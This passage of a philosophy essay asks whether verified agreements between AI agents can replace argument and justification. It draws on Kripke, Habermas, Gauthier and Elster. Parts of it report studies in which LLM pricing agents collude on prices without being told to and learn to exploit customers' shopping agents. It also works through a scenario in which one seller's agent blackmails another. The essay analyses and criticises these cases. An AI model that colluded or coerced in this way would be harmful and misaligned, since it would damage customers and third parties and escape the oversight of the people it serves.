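Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tries to minimize such assumptions. Security analysts use programs called solvers to show, for example, that no attack on a system exists. A solver can display an attack it finds, but has nothing to display if it finds none. The project also found errors in five solvers. Philipp therefore accepts a solver's answer only if it comes with a proof that a separate, verified checker approves. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a human reviews the specifications.

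Each result comes with a list of what users still have to trust, including the core of the proof software, some compilers, the code that reads files and prints verdicts, and the human review. In one test, a copy of a checker with its exit commands swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp has since extended the verification to prevent this. The system also stops the agents from changing a specification after review, but Philipp acknowledges that the specification may have been wrong from the start.

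Other work relies on different assumptions. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) does not assume that the purchasing agent is trustworthy, but it does assume that the cryptography is sound and that uncompromised parties protect their keys.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), a preprint from the company behind the protocol it describes, claims that the protocol needs no trusted party. The protocol is meant to let members of a marketplace check that the operator follows its own admission rules. It relies on five conditions, such as a minimum number of participants and a cap on any one participant's share of the votes. Kroehl concedes that conditions like these at first only shift the need for trust to whoever measures them, since that party could lie. Kroehl's solution is to publish the data so that anyone can repeat the calculation. This removes the need to trust whoever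 did it first, but someone still has to decide which participants count as independent.

The premise that every verification rests on something unverified looks secure, because checks can't go on forever and must either end in an assumption or rely on one another in a circle. But the relocation argument also needs somebody to make a claim about the unverified thing, one that others can dispute. A buyer can rely on an unverified compiler without anyone making such a claim.

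### What the code means

Even with an honest compiler, somebody has to interpret the specification and the code. Ludwig Wittgenstein worried that no rule could determine what to do, because people can interpret any course of action as following it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains how Saul Kripke developed this paradox. In his example, a sceptic tells someone who has only added numbers below 57 that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The answer to 68 + 57 would be 5 instead of 125. Her past answers fit both rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), she cannot appeal to a general instruction she learned either, because the sceptic can reinterpret that too.

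Real computers do something similar. A program that stores quantities in a single byte can count only to 255 and then starts again from 0. If the buyer orders 200 valves and then another 100, the program records 44. It may be adding incorrectly, or it may be correctly following a rule that returns the total to 0 when it reaches 256.

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, discusses an even simpler device, a wire that passes on up to ten electrical pulses but none if it receives more. One observer could call it a copier that fails above ten, and another could call it a perfect device for a rule that gives zero above ten, although the physical facts are the same. Ramos-Díaz reports Kripke's view that a machine follows a definite rule only because of its designers' intentions. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues against Kripke that the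 standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid his criticisms.

If Kripke is right, inspecting the supplier's machine cannot show whether 44 is a mistake. But a buyer that just wants to predict how many valves will arrive needs to know only that the program will record 44 and that the machine will work. Reading the code is not enough to establish even this. In a passage that the philosopher Sébastien Gandon quotes, Wittgenstein remarks that we talk as if a machine's movements were already fixed, and asks whether we forget that its parts can bend, break or melt.

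The buyer needs a standard of correctness to claim that the supplier has broken the agreement. *Computational Intention* points out that a text becomes a specification only when somebody takes it as one. A definition of the greatest common divisor is ordinary mathematics until a programmer adopts it as a specification. A program that gives a different number is then wrong. But people can adopt a standard without arguing for it. A designer can choose one alone, and two companies can use the same published standard without discussing it.

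The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein doesn't require argument either. A community can say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with its own often enough. Two agents could likewise compare their results on thousands of sums and keep trading as long as the results match. Wright (1984) objects that a community can't secure objective meaning any better than an individual can. For example, if both agents' programs start again from zero at 256, their results match and the buyer still gets 44 valves.

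### Ending a dispute without reasons

Suppose the buyer's agent now reads the total as 300 and the supplier's agent reads it as 44. According to the relocation argument, only force, luck or reasons can settle the disagreement.

A convention could instead settle which reading agents use. If trades in a market succeed only when both sides use the same reading, one reading can take over, as a signalling system does in Skyrms's population. A defender of the relocation argument could call this luck, because the outcome depends on which reading starts with a small majority. But if "luck" covers every process that reasons do not guide, the premise is true by definition and no longer supports the argument's conclusion.

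The agents could also stop dealing with each other and find partners that share their reading. Choosing partners this way would preserve both readings, as the split after The DAO preserved two versions of a ledger. All the agents could go on trading without anyone establishing whether 300 or 44 was right.

Another option is a higher-order protocol, a set of rules for disputes about the rules. For instance, three separately written programs could each compute the total, and the majority's answer would bind both sides. Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, give the example of the blockchain Tezos. Its original protocol includes a procedure for approving amendments, which participants can also use to amend the procedure itself.

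A defender could ask why anyone should accept the highest rule. Reijers and colleagues compare such systems to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's account of law, in which each norm gets its validity from another, going back to a "basic norm" that people presuppose and that the system does not contain. For a blockchain, the basic norm is that participants ought to follow the protocol. This suggests that a protocol cannot supply its own authority. But people can presuppose a norm without arguing for it, and an agent might follow the protocol only because it benefits from doing so.

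Kelsen's critic Carl Schmitt denied that a legal system can run by itself, because in an emergency somebody has to make a decision that the rules do not determine. Reijers and colleagues treat his view as a challenge but do not accept it, and they distance themselves from his embrace of Nazism. Even if Schmitt is right that every set of rules eventually meets a case it does not settle, it doesn't follow that the case will be settled by argument, because somebody powerful may simply decide it.

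The premise is false for agents that just want to go on trading, because they can end a dispute without finding out who was right. They only need a result that both will act on. The premise seems convincing because "settle" can also mean finding out who was right, and it is hard to see how the parties could do that without reasons.

Where people do settle disputes by giving reasons, the presuppositions don't apply equally to everyone involved. Lawyers for the buyer and the supplier give reasons to a judge, but each may only want to win. The judge has to hear both sides and decide for the one with the better argument. This fits the conclusion that the presuppositions move to whoever settles the dispute, but only when that person settles it by weighing reasons.

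### Three senses of dependence

The relocation claim can mean that coordination depends on argument in any of three senses:

- *Historical dependence* means that somebody once argued about the design.
- *Practical dependence* means that somebody has to argue when the arrangement breaks down.
- *Conceptual dependence* means that the activity makes no sense without argument.

A bridge may depend historically on engineers' arguments, but it would stay up if everyone forgot them. It depends on argument practically if engineers have to agree on how to repair it. A debate depends on argument conceptually, because arguing is part of what a debate is. Only conceptual dependence would show that no two agents could ever coordinate without discourse. With the other two kinds, agents might still coordinate without it while the arrangement works.

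| Consideration | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Engineers debated the standards that agents use | Historical dependence |
| A hidden change in a compiler | Practical dependence, if people discover it and disagree about what to do |
| Human review of specifications | Practical dependence on judgement, and on argument if reviewers disagree |
| The dispute over The DAO | Practical dependence |
| Kripke on designers' intentions | Conceptual dependence on a standard of correctness, but not on argument |
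| Brandom on meaning | Conceptual dependence on argument, wherever coordination requires meaning |

Brandom's theory is therefore the best way to defend conceptual dependence. To apply it to two FairBots, a defender would have to show that a program works with meanings when it derives another program's action from that program's code, even though its designer may see only a calculation.

### Four cases

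Human designers who write two agents probably draw on past arguments, but they need not have argued with each other. Two programmers who have never met can each write a FairBot out of self-interest, and the programs will cooperate if their limits on proof length are high enough. The relocation claim holds for such a pair only if its defender can name a further step that the trade needs, such as a certification body's statement that the valves are sound. If 44 valves arrive instead of 300, the two companies' managers will probably argue, but that shows only that the managers depend on argument in practice, not that the programs do.

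Agents that revise their own protocol face another version of the regress. An agent might accept a new version of itself only after proving that everything the new version can prove from the same axioms is true. By Löb's theorem, consistent axioms cannot prove this about themselves, so the agent has to accept the new version's reasoning without such a proof or give it weaker axioms. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, supports the premise that something always remains unverified, but an agent can rely on axioms without arguing about them.

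How such agents choose their revisions matters more. If each agent votes for the rules it calculates will benefit it most, a system like Tezos can count the votes without anyone arguing. If an agent instead drops a rule because it cannot answer another agent's objection, the agents are giving and accepting reasons. If programs can argue at all, the presuppositions then still apply to the agents and have not moved to their designers.

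A population whose protocol arose by selection is the clearest counterexample to the relocation argument. Nobody designed the signals in Skyrms's population, so nobody argued about them. If conditions change, agents with better signals replace the others, again without argument. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) reports that shared conventions can also arise among language-model agents without being imposed. That evidence is less clear-cut, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of arguments.

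Some groups of agents may also be developing something like discourse that no designer planned. *The Hermon Moment* describes agents that began to treat collective expectations as reasons to make sacrifices. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If those agents could also question what the group expected of them, they would be taking part in discourse. The sacrifices alone don't show this, because selection or training could also produce them.

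The relocation argument is strongest when two agents face a case that their protocol does not cover. Suppose one agent has paid the other 100 for valves, half of them arrive cracked, and the contract has no rule about cracks. The buyer wants 50 back. The agents could avoid arguing by adopting a rule that a coin toss decides any disputed sum. But a buyer would then gain 25 on average by disputing 50, even if every valve were sound.

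Charging a non-refundable fee of 30 for each dispute would stop the false claims, since a buyer would lose 5 on average by making one. It would also stop the honest claims, because a buyer with cracked valves has the same chance of winning the toss. No other fee would help, since any fee would stop both kinds of claim or neither.

A better rule has to depend on whether the valves are cracked, for example by using a sensor. Somebody then has to decide whether a hairline crack counts, and the new rule may not cover some later case. The agents can still refuse to argue, but they will have to accept some false claims, leave some honest ones unpaid, or stop trading with each other.

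## Whether a verified agreement is also a justified one

Two agents that settle disputes by tossing a coin can verify every toss, but a buyer with cracked valves who loses the toss can still complain that the rule is unjust. People can ask three separate questions about an agreement:

- Will the parties keep it?
- Did they reach it freely and fairly?
- Could everyone it affects accept it?

Verifying an agreement establishes only whether the parties will keep it. A proof or an attestation can also supply evidence about whether the agreement is justified, for instance by showing that one side had to commit before the other, but it cannot determine whether that requirement was unfair.

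Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, concedes that people who accept a norm for good reasons may still break it, because moral insight is a weak motive. Even a justified agreement may therefore need law or code to enforce it.

### The discourse principle

Habermas uses the *discourse principle* to test whether a norm is justified. Under this principle, a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". Practical discourse is argument about what people should do, held under the conditions that he thinks everyone who argues seriously presupposes.

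The principle applies to norms rather than single deals. A customer who dislikes a price has not shown that it is unjustified, since customers would always like to pay less. To show that, they would have to object to the rule that lets sellers charge it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle mainly exposes invalid norms. Agreement reached in the right way is good evidence that a norm is valid, but doesn't make it valid.

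Habermas adds a stricter test for moral norms. Everyone must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects that general observance of the norm would have on each person's interests and values.

Habermas uses "acceptance" to mean agreement based on reasons that convince everyone. He contrasts this with a contract that each party enters for its own ends. Two programs that each commit for their own benefit have made at most a contract in this sense.

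### Bargaining without a common reason

Few trades could pass such a demanding test. A buyer and a supplier may have no common reason for a valve to cost 8 rather than 9. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas accepts compromise in such cases and lets each side agree for its own reasons. The compromise should leave everyone better off than no deal would, and no one should free-ride or contribute more than they gain.

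Habermas lets bargainers keep their power but asks for a procedure that gives all sides an equal opportunity to pressure one another. He thinks people can then presume that the result is fair. A marketplace that let suppliers commit a day before buyers would fail this condition, even if every program ran exactly as written.

Further bargaining cannot settle whether the procedure is fair, because the stronger side would push for rules that favour it. Habermas therefore holds that people have to justify the procedure in discourse, so the discourse principle applies to compromises indirectly. In his model of lawmaking, regulated bargaining happens alongside practical, ethical and moral argument, and participants may not refuse to hear a moral objection to a deal.

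An essay in The Loop, a political science blog, casts doubt on whether negotiation can produce a fair compromise. It argues that each side's concessions should be proportional to the stakes, which the parties can learn only by explaining themselves to each other. Negotiators want to win, so they hide what matters to them, lie and make threats. A zero-knowledge proof could stop a supplier from lying about its costs, but the two sides would still have to decide how much those costs should count.

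### Arguing and bargaining

In *Strategic Uses of Argument*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) compares Habermas's account of argument with Schelling's account of bargaining. People who argue try to convince each other with reasons, while people who bargain use threats and promises, which work only if they are credible. Commitment devices therefore make agents better at bargaining. They don't improve argument, because a bad reason is still bad when the person who gave it can't withdraw it.

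Real negotiators mix the two, and Elster points out that they often disguise threats as warnings. A threat concerns what the speaker will do, while a warning concerns what will happen anyway. At the convention that drafted the US constitution in 1787, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. A few days later he said he had only been predicting how foreign powers would react.

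Negotiators also present their interests as principles to win over neutral listeners. This can restrain them, because someone who appeals to a principle cannot easily demand something that benefits nobody else. Elster calls this effect the civilising force of hypocrisy.

If a seller's agent with readable code warned that prices would collapse without a deal, the other agent could see from the code that the seller itself was going to cut them. But agents that bargain through code have no neutral listeners to win over, so they lose a reason to moderate their demands.

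Argument can also change what people want. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) describes a view of politics as the search for the best compromise between private interests fixed in advance, and contrasts it with views that treat politics as a public activity. The program game resembles the first view, since its payoffs are fixed before anyone submits a program.

### Two sellers fix a price

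Suppose two sellers make identical valves at a cost of 6 per valve. Each of 100 customers wants one valve. Sixty would pay up to 11 and the other forty up to 9. Each seller charges either 8 or 10, and customers buy from the cheaper seller or split equally if the prices match.

| | Both charge 8 | Both charge 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 100 | 120 |
| Customers who buy a valve | 100 | 60 |
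| Total gain to customers | 220 | 60 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. If one seller charges 8 and the other charges 10, the first sells all 100 valves and earns 200, and the second earns nothing. The sellers are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 10 counts as cooperating. If both submit FairBot, both charge 10.

Neither seller has deceived anyone, and both commitments hold. But the sellers together gain 40 while their customers lose 160, and forty customers go without a valve.

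Pricing software can have similar effects without any agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion between language models, cites evidence that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which simple learning programs learned to set prices above the competitive level. It also discusses Fish and colleagues' finding that language models do this without instructions to collude. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), another study found that platforms and sellers can separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

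Such collusion is fragile if it depends on the sellers meeting again. Suppose each seller charges 10 until the other cuts its price, and charges 8 from then on. Cutting the price gains a seller 80 once and costs it 20 in every later period. The high price lasts only if each seller values profit in the next period at least 80% as much as profit now. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience undermine collusion, since the less patient agent has more to gain by cutting its price. Collusion between two FairBots doesn't depend on patience, because a seller that switched to a price-cutting program would face a price of 8 at once. Verification would make this harmful agreement more stable.

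The agreement is justified only if customers could accept a rule that lets competing sellers bind each other to a price. In the case described, they have no reason to. They might accept it if the extra money paid for safety tests that both sellers would otherwise drop. The proof that both programs charge 10 would be the same in either case, so customers would have to hear the sellers' reasons and be able to challenge them.

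### The same price under threat

Goethe University Frankfurt's *Good Reasons Against the “Compromise Paradox”* reports that a compromise can be bad because it disadvantages third parties, as the price agreement does, or because it burdens one side unfairly.

To add an unfair burden, suppose seller A has stolen seller B's customer records. A's agent verifiably commits to publishing them unless B's agent charges 10 and pays A 50. Publication would cost B 100 in compensation and A nothing. If B refuses, both sellers charge 8, and B has nothing left after paying the compensation. If B accepts, it keeps 70 of the 120 it earns, and A gets 170 in total. B accepts, although it would have earned 100 if A had left it alone.

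A has been honest about what it will do, and its agent deletes the records as agreed. The outcome also satisfies the conditions of the commitment folk theorem, because the theft lets A force B's payoff down to 0.

If B can show A's verified code to a judge, B has excellent evidence of the threat. But an ordinary offer has the same form, since a supplier that won't deliver without payment also commits to doing something unwelcome unless it gets money. The difference is that the supplier is entitled to keep its goods and A is not entitled to publish the records, which is not a fact about either program.

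### The contractarian reply

*Contractarians* hold that moral rules are justified if rational people would agree to them for their own benefit. The political philosopher Margaret Moore quotes Gauthier's claim that morality can arise from the "non-moral premises of rational choice". On this view, rational agreement from a fair starting point is the only justification a rule needs, so Gauthier, whose translucent agents cooperate with those they judge to be cooperative, would see no need for a separate test based on discourse.

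According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the starting point matters because the parties return to it if they fail to agree. The economist John Harsanyi placed it at the outcome if the parties carry out their threats, and the economist James Buchanan at the outcome if they interact without cooperating. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both. He requires a starting point that excludes any advantage people have gained by making others worse off, a condition he calls the *proviso*. He adapts it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

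The two sellers earn 240 in total by charging 10. If they divide the gain from agreeing equally, the starting point determines what each gets.

| Starting point | A starts with | B starts with | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A carries out its threat | 100 | 0 | 170 | 70 |
| Without the theft | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

The blackmail gives A exactly what it would get from an equal division that starts at the threat point. Gauthier's proviso excludes that starting point, so he can condemn the blackmail without mentioning discourse.

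He can also object to the high price on the customers' behalf. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier mainly uses agreement to justify constraints on how people act, and a constraint on pricing affects customers as well as sellers. Sellers and customers together gain 420 when the price is 8 but only 300 when it is 10. If customers could join the bargain, they could pay the sellers 50 in total to keep the price at 8. The sellers would then have 250 and the customers 170, compared with 240 and 60 at a price of 10, so rational parties who could all bind themselves would not choose the higher price.

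This reply is strong because it reaches the expected verdict in both cases and assumes only that people pursue their own interests. It also shows that the customers' complaint doesn't depend on accepting Habermas's theory.

### Who decides where the bargain starts

A discourse theorist would ask what justifies the starting point. Lehning quotes Gauthier's remark that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". In Gauthier's theory, the agreement is based on rights the parties already have, so it cannot justify those rights.

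This causes trouble when the parties dispute a right. Suppose A says it didn't steal the records, because its own staff compiled them before moving to B. If A is correct, it may be entitled to publish them, and the bargain should start from 100 and 0. If B is correct, it should start from 100 each. The sellers cannot settle this by bargaining, since they would first need a starting point for that bargain. The discourse theorist concludes that they have to exchange reasons both could accept, and that the customers named in the records should have a say too.

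Gauthier's answer appeals only to interests. He imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves agree to continue serving them. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep the bargain. People who want others to keep a bargain willingly should therefore not base it on coercion.

That answer works only if people can stop complying. If B's agent has irrevocably committed to paying A 50 every month, the payments continue after A has deleted the records and lost its power to threaten. Binding code removes the instability that gave A a self-interested reason to start from a fair position. Gauthier could still call the blackmail unjust, but he would find it harder to show that A had anything to gain by refraining from it.

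A contractarian could respond that discourse ethics also starts from an assumption. Habermas assumes participants who would rather resolve their conflict by communicating than by violence or even compromise. This is false of A, which prefers blackmail. Habermas also no longer claims to deduce his stricter moral test from the rules of argument, and now presents it as a hypothesis. Neither theory, then, can prove to a determined blackmailer that it should stop.

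The discourse theorist still has an advantage once A defends itself. When A says that the records belong to it, it gives a reason and invites B to dispute that reason. We can't use Gauthier's theory to work out what a fair bargain would be until that dispute is resolved.

### Agents that claim no legitimacy

Someone might dismiss the issue by arguing that the sellers' agents were only trying to coordinate and never claimed that the price was just, so it is a mistake to criticise them for failing to justify it.

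This reply is enough when coordination affects nobody else, as when two agents choose a file format. It also supports the narrow form of the bypass claim, because code and incentives fully explain why each seller could count on the other, and the coordination succeeded even though the price was unjust. The customers' objection does not establish the relocation claim, which requires a step without which the coordination would have failed.

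But the reply also implies that nobody has justified the price. A customer who cannot afford a valve has the same complaint whether or not the sellers claim to be fair. If the sellers' managers answer that the price is reasonable, they raise a validity claim, and customers can ask for reasons. If the managers say nothing, the agreement may hold, but they have given customers no reason to accept it.

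The sellers may also need other people's help to enforce the price. If one cuts its price and the other sues, the seller who sues has to argue that the agreement is lawful, and courts in most countries refuse to enforce price-fixing. A smart contract would transfer the deposit without hearing from the customers.
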